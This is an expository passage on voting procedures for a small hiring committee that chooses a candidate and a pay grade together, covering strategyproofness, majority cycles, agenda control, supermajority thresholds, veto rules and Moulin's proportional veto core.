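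Candidates seldom fall into a natural order like this. With three or more finalists and no restriction on how members may rank them, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategyproof rule either makes one member a dictator or lets at most two finalists ever win. In practice, a committee can therefore have a fully strategyproof procedure with two finalists but not with three.

A rule that responds to trade-offs between candidate and grade gives up strategyproofness, however it is designed. Le Breton and Sen show that only dictatorships remain strategyproof once the possible rankings go beyond what they call the tops separable domain. In that domain, a member's best grade is the same whoever is hired, and their best candidate is the same at every grade. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) extends the study of decomposable rules to some preferences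 that meet a weaker condition, semi-separability, but only for a specially structured set of rankings.

Rejecting separate votes seems a fairly easy choice for the nine-member committee. Separate votes are not strategyproof for these members, since a member of group 1 does better by voting for the low grade. The committee would be ignoring the trade-offs without getting the protection against strategic voting that is supposed to justify doing so.

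### Changing the questions

A committee can also keep separate majority votes but change the questions. In 1974 the US Congress stopped setting its budget item by item and began voting first on total spending and then on how to divide it. Gershkov and colleagues ask when such a change leaves voters better off.

In the model, voters decide two numbers, such as two budgets. Each voter has an ideal point, and their loss is the squared distance between that point and the result. The mean of the ideal points minimizes the total loss, but a rule that chose the mean would reward voters for exaggerating. Separate majority votes on the two numbers produce the two medians. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating under this rule, but the medians may be some distance from the mean.

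Voting on the sum and difference of the two budgets instead rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The mean stays in place, but the medians usually move. Because voters care only about straight-line distance, their preferences are still separable on the new axes, and they still have no reason to vote insincerely. If swapping the two ideal budgets leaves their joint distribution unchanged, their difference is symmetric around zero, so its median equals its mean and any remaining gap between median and mean is in the sum.

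Gershkov and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the smallest possible expected loss by the expected loss under voting:

efficiency = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + *d*²),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the ideal points on the two questions and *d* is the distance from the voting result to the mean. For very large electorates, efficiency is at least 50 per cent whatever the distribution and however the axes are turned.

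Voting on the sum and the difference raises the guarantee to 88 per cent under stricter conditions. The ideal points on the two questions must be independent and follow the same log-concave distribution, such as a normal, uniform or exponential distribution. The squared gap between mean and median is then at most about 0.28σ², so efficiency is at least 2 / 2.28, or roughly 88 per cent.

That is a worst case, and the actual improvement may be small. If both ideal budgets follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, separate votes are already about 91 per cent efficient, and voting on the sum and difference raises this to about 97 per cent. The change can also make the outcome worse, as it does in an example Gershkov and colleagues give with three possible budget levels.

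The 88 per cent figure is of little use for nine people choosing between Ada and Ben. It assumes a very large number of voters, and the method involves adding the two quantities being decided, which is impossible with a candidate and a pay grade. A committee setting pay for two similar posts could use the method more directly, by voting first on the total pay and then on the difference between the two salaries.

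As a rough equivalent for the four pairs, the chair could ask whether pay should follow experience, where yes means Ada-high or Ben-low and no means Ada-low or Ben-high. If members vote according to their favourite pair, no wins 5–4. Putting this question on the same slip as the vote on the candidate still gives Ben-high, because Ben also wins 5–4. But if the experience question comes first, the second vote is between Ada-low and Ben-high, and Ada-low wins 6–3. A chair who expects members to vote this way can therefore get any pair except Ben-high by choosing which question comes first.

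### Testing for separability

Before it chooses a procedure, the committee can ask each member two questions on an anonymous slip:

- Does your ranking of the grades depend on which candidate we appoint?
- Does your ranking of the candidates depend on the grade?

If every member answers no to both questions, separate votes are a good choice. If only the first question gets a yes from anyone, the committee should vote on the candidate and then on the grade. If only the second does, it should vote on the grade first. If both questions get a yes, as they would from the nine members, a joint vote on candidate-grade pairs is safer.

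People may not notice this kind of dependence when thinking in the abstract. A member can check for it by writing down how they rank the grades for each candidate and the candidates at each grade. The preferences are separable if all the grade rankings match and all the candidate rankings match. With three candidates and five grades, this takes eight short lists, which is not much less work than ranking the 15 candidate-grade pairs.

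Even with a few yes answers, the committee can still vote separately if everyone already knows how one of the votes will turn out. For example, if eight of the nine members want Ben whatever the grade, and everybody knows it, they can all vote on the grade with Ben in mind.

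## Voting on whole pairs by majority

In a joint vote by majority, sincere votes from the nine members decide the six contests as follows.

| Contest | Winner | Votes | Groups voting for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-low v Ada-low | Ben-low | 5–4 | 3 and 4 |
| Ben-low v Ada-high | Ben-low | 5–4 | 3 and 4 |
| Ben-low v Ben-high | Ben-low | 6–3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Ada-low v Ada-high | Ada-low | 7–2 | 2, 3 and 4 |
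| Ada-low v Ben-high | Ada-low | 6–3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Ada-high v Ben-high | Ada-high | 6–3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Ben-low wins all three of its contests and is therefore the Condorcet winner, although only two members rank it first. The results also rank all four pairs: Ben-low, Ada-low, Ada-high, Ben-high. If Ben turned down the low grade, the committee would offer Ada the job at the low grade before raising its offer to Ben.

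Each of the nine members can rank the four pairs on one ballot, and the chair can work out all six contests from those rankings without holding separate votes.

### May's theorem

May's theorem, the usual justification for deciding each contest by majority, sets three conditions for a choice between two options:

- Anonymity: the result depends on how many members vote each way, not on who they are.
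- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike.
- Positive responsiveness: if a member switches towards the winning option, it still wins, and if the options were tied, one switch breaks the tie.

Majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Anonymity means that only the two options' vote totals matter. Neutrality then requires a tie when the totals are equal. Under positive responsiveness, one extra vote turns that tie into a win, and further votes for the same option cannot undo it.

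Several common practices break one of the conditions. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, notes that a chair's casting vote violates anonymity and that a rule keeping the status quo after a tie violates neutrality. This committee needs neither, because its nine members all vote and so cannot tie.

The theorem supports using majority rule in each of the six contests, but it doesn't support any particular way of combining their results. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) extends May's conditions to lists of more than two options and finds that almost every standard rule meets them, including Borda. With only two pairs to choose from, plurality, veto and Borda would all give the same result as majority rule.

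A different theorem, from Dasgupta and Maskin's *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008), gives majority rule some support on longer lists. It concerns five conditions, including anonymity, neutrality and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. No rule satisfies all five for every combination of rankings the members might hold. Majority rule fails when the majorities form a cycle, but it satisfies the conditions over a larger class of possible rankings than essentially any other rule.

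### A cycle with three members

Suppose a smaller committee has three members. All of them rank Ben-high last, and they rank the other pairs like this:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada-high | Ben-low | Ada-low |
| 2 | Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-high |
| 3 | Ada-low | Ada-high | Ben-low |

Member 1 wants Ada but expects her to leave within a year if the committee underpays her, and would rather have Ben than take that risk. Member 2 wants to save money and slightly prefers Ben. Member 3 wants Ada, preferably at the low grade.

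Ada-high beats Ben-low 2–1, Ben-low beats Ada-low 2–1, and Ada-low beats Ada-high 2–1. Each of the three pairs loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the committee votes between two pairs and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines which pair wins.

| First vote | Pair that joins for the second vote | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all think ahead |
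|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-high v Ben-low | Ada-low | Ada-low | Ben-low |
| Ben-low v Ada-low | Ada-high | Ada-high | Ada-low |
| Ada-low v Ada-high | Ben-low | Ben-low | Ada-high |

If members vote sincerely, the pair that joins last always wins. Members who think ahead can prevent this. In the first order, they know that Ada-high would later lose to Ada-low, so the first vote is in effect between Ada-low and Ben-low. Member 1 therefore votes for Ben-low against their own favourite, and Ben-low wins. But a chair who expects this can still get any of the three pairs by choosing the order.

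Cycles can also occur when all preferences are separable. In an example of Miller's, translated into pairs, one member ranks the pairs Ada-low, Ada-high, Ben-low, Ben-high. A second ranks them Ada-high, Ben-high, Ada-low, Ben-low, and a third ranks them Ben-low, Ben-high, Ada-low, Ada-high. Separate votes choose Ada and the low grade, each by 2–1. Yet Ben-high beats Ada-low 2–1, because the second member cares more about the grade and the third cares more about the candidate, and each is outvoted on that question. Ben-high loses to both Ada-high and Ben-low, and both of those lose to Ada-low, which completes the cycle.

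A legislature's vote on a bill and an amendment has the same structure. In the 1950s, Representative Adam Clayton Powell regularly proposed amendments to bar racial discrimination in programmes that gave federal money to the states. In Miller's account of the vote on school aid, Northern Democrats preferred the amended bill, then the original bill, then no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the original bill, then no bill, then the amended bill. Republicans preferred no bill, then the amended bill, then the original bill. No bloc had a majority. If the House voted first on the amendment and then on the bill, members voting sincerely would add the amendment and then defeat the bill, although a majority preferred the original bill to no bill. The political scientist William Riker made this a standard example of a cycle, though Gerry Mackie has disputed many of Riker's cases.

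### Why the nine members have no cycle

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot form a cycle if the options lie along a line and every member has single-peaked preferences on it. If the number of members is also odd, the Condorcet winner is the median member's favourite, a result known as the median voter theorem.

The nine members' preferences happen to fit such a line, which runs from the best offer to Ada to the best offer to Ben, with the cheaper offers in between: Ada-high, Ada-low, Ben-low, Ben-high. Two members favour Ada-high, two Ada-low, two Ben-low and three Ben-high, so the median member, fifth from the left, favours Ben-low. Ben-low gets at least five votes against any other pair, because the median member is joined by everyone further right when the alternative is one of Ada's pairs, and by everyone further left when it is Ben-high.

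No ordering of the pairs along a line makes all three committee members' preferences single-peaked. A member with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of any three options last, but each of the three pairs in the cycle is some member's last choice among the three.

One changed ranking would give the nine-member committee a cycle. Suppose one member of group 4 decides that the post needs the authority of the high grade, and that this matters more than who fills it. The member still prefers Ben to Ada at either grade, but now ranks the pairs Ben-high, Ada-high, Ben-low, Ada-low. Ada-high then beats Ben-low 5–4, Ben-low still beats Ada-low 5–4, and Ada-low still beats Ada-high, now by 6–3. The new ranking is separable, but it doesn't fit the line.

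### Two dimensions

Choosing a candidate and a grade involves two questions, and the median voter theorem does not extend to two dimensions. The reason is easiest to see when both questions are about money. Suppose three members must set a salary and a research budget. Each has an ideal combination and prefers results closer to it. On a graph, the three ideal points form a triangle.

If a proposal is not on the line through two members' ideal points, the nearest point on that line is closer to both ideals, so those two of the three members prefer it. No proposal can be on all three such lines, so every proposal loses to some other proposal.

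Charles Plott's 1967 theorem shows that unbeaten proposals are rare. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, state it for a finite number of voters with smooth preferences, at most one of whom considers the proposal ideal. No small change can then beat the proposal if and only if the remaining voters can be matched in twos, with the two voters in each match wanting to move the result in exactly opposite directions. In a committee of nine, one member would have to consider the proposal ideal, and the other eight would have to form four such matches. A slight change in one member's view would usually break the symmetry.

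However, an ideal shared by several members can be unbeaten without any symmetry, which matters for small committees. McKelvey and colleagues give an example with five voters, two of whom share an ideal point while the other three surround it unevenly. This could easily happen when colleagues settle on the same round figure.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when every proposal would lose a majority vote to some other, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other, if people vote sincerely and prefer proposals closer to their own ideal. The votes can even end at a proposal that everybody likes less than another available one. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

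That can happen on a short list too. Suppose the three-member committee adds Ada-entry, and every member ranks it just below Ada-low. The chair puts Ben-low against Ada-low, the winner against Ada-high, and the next winner against Ada-entry. Ben-low, Ada-high and Ada-entry win in turn, each by 2–1. Ada gets the job at the entry grade, although all three members would rather appoint her at the low grade. If they all voted with the later votes in mind, Ben-low would win instead.

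But McKelvey's theorems assume a continuous range of proposals, in which the chair can always find another one that a majority prefers to the last. The committee has no candidate halfway between Ada and Ben, and a published pay scale has only a few steps, so the theorems do not show that a cycle among four pairs is likely. Similarly, Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, shows that conditions that rule out cycles on a finite list become very restrictive in a space of several dimensions, where even modest differences of taste violate them.

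Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways between them, and Miller finds that 12 of these, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance that three options have no Condorcet winner rises to about 8 per cent with 11 voters and stays below 9 per cent however many people vote. Adding options raises the chance more. It is about 16 per cent with nine voters and four options, and in a very large electorate it is about 50 per cent with 11 options and 85 per cent with 50. A list of 15 pairs would therefore carry a serious risk of having no Condorcet winner.

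Miller regards these figures as close to a worst case, because even a slight tendency towards single-peaked preferences makes cycles much rarer. Researchers have found few clear examples of cycles in practice, partly because most elections do not record full rankings. These findings are less reassuring for a committee choosing pairs, because the candidate and the pay grade may divide its members differently.

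### What a chair can achieve

If the nine original members all vote sincerely, the order of the votes makes no difference, because Ben-low beats every other pair. When there is a cycle, a chair may have a great deal of influence, even without knowing how the members will vote.

In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study a hiring committee that ranks its options in case the first choice declines. The chair has no vote but decides which two options the committee compares next. Once the committee has placed x above y and y above z, it ranks x above z without voting on that pair.

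The chair can start with a vote between their two least favourite options, then put the winner against the third least favourite, and so on until their favourite enters last. That settles first place, and the chair repeats the process for each lower place. Curello and Sinander prove that even a chair who knew how every vote would go could not have obtained a ranking unambiguously closer to their own.

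Suppose the chair of the three-member committee wants Ada-low first, Ada-high second and Ben-low third. The chair first calls a vote between Ada-high and Ben-low, and Ada-high wins. Ada-low then beats Ada-high. The committee has now adopted the chair's ranking without voting between Ada-low and Ben-low, a contest that Ben-low would have won.

The method works because it avoids two mistakes. After Ada-high has beaten Ben-low, putting Ada-low, the chair's favourite, against Ben-low would waste an opportunity, because a win over Ada-high would place Ada-low above both. If Ben-low had won that vote instead, putting Ada-low against Ada-high next would be a needless risk, because a loss would place Ada-low below Ben-low too, without a vote between them. Curello and Sinander show that a chair's strategy has their guarantee exactly when it never makes either mistake.

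The result assumes that the vote between two options does not depend on earlier votes. This is plausible if members vote sincerely, but less so if they notice what the chair is doing. If the majorities form no cycle, every voting order produces the same ranking.

Agenda control is also a practical concern. Plott and Levine (1978) studied it in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* partly because they belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its aircraft. A few hundred possible fleets remained, members disagreed strongly, and the club planned to decide by majority vote at one meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision.

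In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) argue that the chair's power is usually limited even when proposals can vary continuously. They draw every line that has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, then the smallest circle that touches all these lines. One vote can move the result away from the circle's centre by at most its diameter. If the diameter represents £1,000, moving the result £10,000 further out takes at least ten votes. Members would probably notice such a long agenda, especially as it may have to alternate between very different proposals.

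A rule about the order of votes can also restrain the chair. If the status quo must enter the voting last, the final result must be either the status quo or something that beats it. A final vote between the surviving pair and leaving the post empty has this effect, though if several pairs in a cycle all beat the empty post, the chair could still choose among them.

Collecting full rankings and counting all six contests is better, because the chair then has no order to choose. The committee still needs a rule for cycles, and in a small group the obvious rules can end in ties. Tideman's ranked pairs, for example, accepts the largest margins first, but all three margins are equal in the three-member cycle. In the altered nine-member committee, the method accepts Ada-low's 6–3 win over Ada-high and is left with two 5–4 results. Accepting one makes Ben-low the winner, while accepting the other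 elects Ada-low. The committee should therefore agree on a final tie-break before it votes, even if that means drawing lots.

### Requiring a larger majority

Another way to deal with cycles is to require more than a bare majority for one option to defeat another. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which a 64 per cent requirement guarantees an unbeaten option in any number of dimensions. That option is the favourite of the mean voter, whose views on each dimension are the average of everyone's.

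The result assumes a very large electorate, in which a straight cut through the space of voters' views separates the supporters of any two options. It also assumes that those views follow a log-concave distribution, which rules out separate camps with a gap between them. The mean voter is on the same side of the cut as everyone else who prefers the mean voter's favourite to a rival. That side contains at least 1/*e* of the voters, or about 36.8 per cent, so the rival can get at most about 63.2 per cent.

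Nine people in four groups do not form such a distribution, but they can still adopt the threshold, which for nine members means six votes. In the altered committee, this breaks the cycle by disregarding both 5–4 results. Ada-high and Ben-high each still lose a contest, but Ben-low and Ada-low are now both unbeaten, and the committee has no way to choose between them. The same happens in the original committee, which had no cycle and where Ben-low would otherwise have won outright. In a committee of three, the rule does not break the cycle, because two votes out of three is about 67 per cent, which meets the threshold.

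Requiring seven of the nine votes to win a contest would rule out every cycle among four pairs. At most two members could oppose each step of a cycle, so at most eight could oppose any of its four steps. At least one member would then have to support every step and so prefer a pair to itself, which is impossible. But the requirement would leave most contests undecided. In the original committee, only Ada-low's 7–2 win over Ada-high would count, and Ben-high would be unbeaten even though six members rank it last. In the altered committee, no contest would reach seven votes, so all four pairs would be unbeaten.

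A high threshold therefore needs a default option, and it gives that option an advantage. This can make sense for changing an established rule, but it makes less sense for a new appointment, where neither Ada nor Ben has a claim to be the default.

### Slight and strong preferences

Majority rule counts slight and strong preferences equally. Ben-low beats Ada-low 5–4 even if the five members in groups 3 and 4 only slightly prefer Ben-low and the other four strongly prefer Ada-low.

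The committee might try to avoid this by asking members to score the strength of their preference from 1 to 10. If members score honestly, and the five give 1 point each to Ben-low while the four give 10 each to Ada-low, Ada-low wins by 40 points to 5. But each of the five would do better by claiming a stronger preference. If all nine members give 10, Ben-low wins by 50 to 40, the same outcome as the 5–4 vote. The scores would change the result only if some members were more honest than others.

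Maskin makes the same objection to rules that rely on stated intensities of preference, which give people a reason to misreport even when there are only two options. In a majority vote between two options, members have no intensity to exaggerate. Dasgupta and Maskin also prove a more general result about rules that are strategyproof, treat all voters alike and all options alike, and meet three other standard conditions. If any rule meets all these conditions on a given set of possible rankings, majority rule is the only one that does.

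This seems a good reason not to add up scores, at least in a committee whose members strongly want to win. It is a weaker reason to ignore intensity altogether. Borda uses the positions of other pairs in each member's ranking as some indication of intensity, and members can also say how strongly they feel before they vote. Ada-low loses 5–4, so it would win if one of the five decided that the choice mattered more to the other side and switched.

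## Veto: voting against the worst pair

Under the veto rule, each of the nine members votes against one pair. If they vote sincerely, only two pairs receive any votes.

| Pair | Votes against | Groups voting against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada-low | 0 | None |
| Ben-low | 0 | None |
| Ada-high | 3 | 4 |
| Ben-high | 6 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Ada-low and Ben-low tie for first place. Ben-high, which won under both plurality and separate votes, comes last.

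The veto ballot suits the members of group 3, who want Ben but not at the high grade. They could not state this condition in the separate votes, but here they can vote against Ben-high without opposing Ben.

But a veto ballot records only which pair a member ranks last. Groups 1, 2 and 3 have three different favourites, yet they cast identical ballots. No ballot shows whether a member prefers Ada-low or Ben-low, so the committee needs a tie-break, and the tie-break decides who gets the job. A majority vote between the two pairs selects Ben-low, 5–4. Choosing the pair with fewer third places selects Ada-low, which three members rank third, while four rank Ben-low third.

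Baharad and Danziger (2018), in *Voting in Hiring Committees*, criticise veto for these ties. In their model, three members with imperfect information choose among three candidates. Veto is never the scoring rule most likely to pick an able candidate, because it ignores useful information whenever it ends in a tie. Giving second place slightly less than first breaks some of the ties and otherwise leaves the winner unchanged. The nine-member committee could similarly give 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 points for first to fourth place. Ada-low would then win by 8.90 points to 8.89.

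### How many members can block a pair

Suppose *k* of the *n* members vote against a pair. That pair can win or tie for first only if every other pair also has at least *k* votes against it. With *m* pairs, that takes at least *mk* votes, and the committee has only *n*. So any group larger than *n*/*m* can block a pair by voting against it, whatever the other members do.

For nine members and four pairs, *n*/*m* is 2.25, so three members can always block a pair. Two members may fail to block one, because if the other seven split their votes 3, 2 and 2 among the other pairs, the pair the two oppose still ties for first.

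Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) point out in *k-ApprovalVeto* that no rule can give smaller groups this protection. If the members divide into *m* equal groups and each group ranks a different pair last, letting every group block its last choice would leave no winner.

The number of members needed to block a pair falls as the list of pairs grows. In a committee of nine, it takes four members to block one of three pairs, but only two to block one of five. With ten or more pairs, one member is enough.

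### Lists longer than the committee

Three candidates and four grades make 12 pairs. Nine members can vote against at most nine of them, so at least three pairs get no votes against them and tie for first. The tie will often be larger. If every member's last choice is at the top or bottom of the pay scale, all six pairs at the two middle grades tie for first.

On such a list, a single vote against a pair also defeats it, even if the other eight members all rank it first. Giving each member one vote therefore lets any member exclude a pair, but does not give the committee enough votes to settle on one.

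### Striking pairs in turn

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed a different use of vetoes in 1978. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, and Sauermann, in *An Experimental Study of Voting by Veto*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member proposes one option, and the committee adds the status quo, which gives *n* + 1 options.
2. The committee draws lots for the order of voting.
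3. Each member in turn strikes out the option they like least among those left.

The option that remains after *n* strikes cannot be anyone's last choice, because each member would have struck their last choice if it was still on the list. Members also have a reason to propose something their colleagues can accept, since any colleague may strike a one-sided proposal.

The three-member committee in the section on majority voting has four pairs to choose from, which is the right number for this method. All three members rank Ben-high last, and majorities form a cycle among the other three pairs. If each member sincerely strikes the remaining pair they rank lowest, the result depends on who goes first.

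| First to strike | Pair left at the end |
|---|---|
| Member 1 | Ada-low |
| Member 2 | Ada-high |
| Member 3 | Ben-low |

Whoever goes first strikes out Ben-high, and the other two then remove the first member's two favourites, so the first member always ends up with their third choice. They would do better to leave Ben-high for a colleague to strike, which is a form of strategic voting. Drawing lots for the order is fair to the members, but here it also leaves the appointment to chance.

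The procedure does not fit nine members and four pairs, because three strikes would settle the matter and six members would have no say.

### The proportional veto principle

In 1981 Hervé Moulin extended the idea from individuals to groups. Under his proportional veto principle, a group of *t* out of *n* members may veto

*v*(*t*) = ⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1

of the *m* options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the largest whole number below the group's proportional share of the list. For nine members, it gives:

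| Members in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes with 4 pairs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vetoes with 12 pairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

A group blocks a pair if there is some set of other pairs that all its members prefer, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The proportional veto core consists of the pairs that no group can block. In the nine-member committee:

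- Ben-high is blocked. Groups 1, 2 and 3 prefer all three other pairs, so they need one veto, and as six members they have two.
- Ada-high is blocked. Group 4 prefers all three other pairs, and its three members have the one veto they need.
- Ben-low is in the core. Groups 1 and 2 prefer both of Ada's pairs, but they need two vetoes to remove both of Ben's, and four members have only one.
- Ada-low is in the core. Groups 3 and 4 prefer Ben-low, but they need three vetoes to remove everything else, and five members have two. Group 4 alone prefers both of Ben's pairs, but it needs two vetoes and has one.

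The core is therefore Ada-low and Ben-low, the same two pairs that tied under the ordinary veto rule. The two methods can disagree. Suppose five members rank the pairs Ada-low, Ada-high, Ben-low, Ben-high. The other four rank Ben-low first and Ben-high second, and split evenly over which of Ada's pairs is worst. Under the ordinary rule, the five all vote against Ben-high, and Ben-low wins with no votes against it. Under Moulin's principle, the five have two vetoes and can remove both of Ben's pairs. The core is then Ada-low alone, so proportional vetoes can protect a majority as well as a minority.

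Moulin proved that the core is never empty if all members of a blocking group must prefer the same set of options to the option they veto. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that the core can be empty if each member need only prefer the same number of options. Suppose one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The first voter vetoes *c* and the second vetoes *a*. Together they veto *b*, because each prefers one option to it, though not the same one, so the core is empty.

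The core also excludes any pair that everyone ranks below the same other pair. That removes Ben-entry, which tied for first under the ordinary veto rule. Adding Ben-top no longer helps Ben-high either. But the result still depends on which pairs are listed. If the committee added two low-grade versions of Ben-low that everyone ranked just below it, groups 3 and 4 could together veto three of the six pairs, which would be enough to block Ada-low.

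### Choosing one pair from the core

The core often contains several options. When Ianovski and Kondratev generated random rankings for nine voters and four options, the core contained about 53 per cent of the options on average.

Moulin's method for choosing one gives each option several tokens, which members take turns striking out. This committee can use seven tokens per pair and three strikes per member. That makes 28 tokens and 27 strikes, so one token is left, and its pair wins. The winning pair is always in the core, but the order of the strikes determines whether it is Ada-low or Ben-low.

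Ianovski and Kondratev avoid the problem by having everyone strike at once, a rule they call veto by consumption. Each option starts at the same size. All members use up their lowest-ranked option at the same speed, moving to their next-lowest remaining option when it runs out. The last option to run out wins.

Suppose each pair starts with 60 points and each member removes one point per round.

| Points left | Ada-high | Ada-low | Ben-low | Ben-high |
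|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After 10 rounds | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| After 16 rounds | 0 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| After 25 rounds | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Ada-low wins because, once Ben-high is eliminated, groups 1 and 2 start voting against Ben-low immediately, while groups 3 and 4 must finish eliminating Ada-high before they start on Ada-low. A chair can do this count from ordinary ranked ballots. Ties are also rare. Across a million random sets of rankings for nine voters and four options, the average number of winners was 1.01.

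A committee filling several posts needs a version of the principle for sets of winners. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) provide one in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, for cases where members have to live with everything the group selects. One of their examples is a department adopting ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. They prove that a group can meet their standard by repeatedly applying a rule such as veto by consumption and removing each winner from the list. A committee choosing candidate-grade pairs would also have to remove the winning candidate's other grades, and the theorem does not cover that step.

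### Combining approvals and vetoes

The core protects minorities but gives no special weight to first choices. Kizilkaya and Kempe's paper examines a family of rules called *k*-approval veto, which lets a committee choose a balance:

1. Each member approves their top *k* options, and each option starts with one point per approval.
2. Each member also has *k* votes against. The chair counts these one at a time, and each takes a point from that member's lowest-ranked remaining option.
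3. If that option has no points left, it drops out and the vote moves to the member's next-lowest option.
4. Any option still on the list at the end wins.

When *k* equals the number of options, every option starts with the same score, and the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. When *k* is 1, each option's starting score is the number of voters who rank it first, so a popular option can survive many votes against it.

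An example from Ianovski and Kondratev shows the difference. Of 100 people, 60 rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. With *k* = 1, *a* starts with 60 points, and its 40 opponents have too few votes to remove it, so *a* wins. With *k* = 2, *a* still starts with 60 points, but its opponents now have 80 votes, so *b* wins.

Kizilkaya and Kempe measure what this protection costs by treating voters and options as points in a space, where each voter ranks nearer options higher. A rule that uses only rankings cannot see the distances, so it may elect an option that is further from the voters in total than the best one. In the worst case, the winner's total distance is 2·min(*k* + 1, *m*) − 1 times the best option's. For nine members and four pairs, the guarantees are:

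| *k* | Members who can be sure of excluding a pair they all rank last | Worst-case distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |

No rule can guarantee a ratio better than 3 without using chance. Up to *k* = 3, each increase in *k* lets a smaller group exclude its last choice but makes the ratio worse. With *k* = 2, for example, four members can cast eight votes against a pair that starts with at most five points, one from each of their colleagues. Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 changes neither guarantee. In the nine-member example, the possible winners are Ada-low and Ben-low at every value of *k*, and the order of the votes against decides between them.

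These are worst cases, and distance is a more natural idea for pay than for candidates. A larger *k* also does not improve every measure of fairness. If a result is judged by its distance from the furthest voter, the worst-case ratio is 3 for every *k*. Kizilkaya and Kempe do not explain this mismatch, and they do not know whether another rule could offer the same protection while giving up less.

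### How close other rules come to the core

A committee might prefer a more familiar rule if it usually picks something in the core. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) tested several such rules in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They used a language model to simulate 100 voters ranking 100 statements on each of six political topics, repeating the simulation ten times per topic. Each rule then chose a statement using a sample of only 20 voters and 20 statements.

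They scored each chosen statement against the full set of rankings. A group normally blocks a statement if the group's share of the voters, plus the share of statements that all its members prefer to that one, exceeds 1. The score, ε, is the smallest increase in that threshold that leaves no group able to block the chosen statement. A statement in the core scores 0.

| Rule | Lowest topic average | Highest topic average |
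|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0005 | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0030 | 0.0108 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0050 | 0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0128 | 0.0865 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.0072 | 0.0609 |

(The Schulze rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places.)

On all six topics, Borda came closest to the core among the standard rules, and plurality did worse than a random choice. Chooi and colleagues did not test the ordinary veto rule. The standard rules ranked the same way in real preference data, including Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. This makes the result more persuasive than simulated voters alone would, although none of these settings closely resembles nine colleagues choosing among four pairs.

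Borda still offers no guarantee. On abortion, the most divisive topic, one sample in eight had a Borda winner with an ε of at least 0.01. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the core option with the highest Borda score. In the nine-member committee, Ada-low wins under this rule by 17 points to 16.

### When a majority's favourite loses

The main objection to veto is that it rewards bland options. A pair that all nine members rank third out of four has no votes against it, so no other pair can finish ahead of it. Suppose everyone ranks Ben-low third, and each of the other three pairs is the last choice of three members. Ben-low wins outright, although it would lose to each of the others 6–3 in a head-to-head vote. Moulin's principle does not help, because each group of three can block its last choice, which leaves only Ben-low in the core.

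A large majority's favourite can also lose. If six members rank Ada-high first and three rank it last, those three can block it under either method.

Ianovski and Kondratev answer that this is sometimes the right result. In their example, 60 people prefer *a* and 40 rank it last, while nobody ranks *b* last. If the options are presidents, they see a good case for *a*, because 60 per cent of the public would constantly oppose *b*'s initiatives. But if they are meeting times, *a* would leave the hall half empty, and if they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* would be unlikely to stop the violence. In cases like the last two, the choice should depend on how many people would find a result unacceptable.

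A new head of department needs the support of most colleagues, while a new member of a small team has to work with all of them. The defence of veto is convincing when a member ranks a pair last because they could not accept it, perhaps because the salary would be unfair to existing staff. But every member has to rank something last, even one who would be content with all four pairs, and the veto ballot counts that last place the same as a real objection.

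The committee could let members with no serious objection leave the ballot blank, but this would lead to more ties. If the three members of group 4 did so, Ada-high would join Ada-low and Ben-low in first place.

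## Approval: marking every acceptable pair

Under approval, a member who finds all four pairs acceptable does not have to vote against any of them. A member with one clear favourite can mark it alone, as under plurality. A member who seriously objects to one pair can mark the other three, which has the same effect as voting against that pair.

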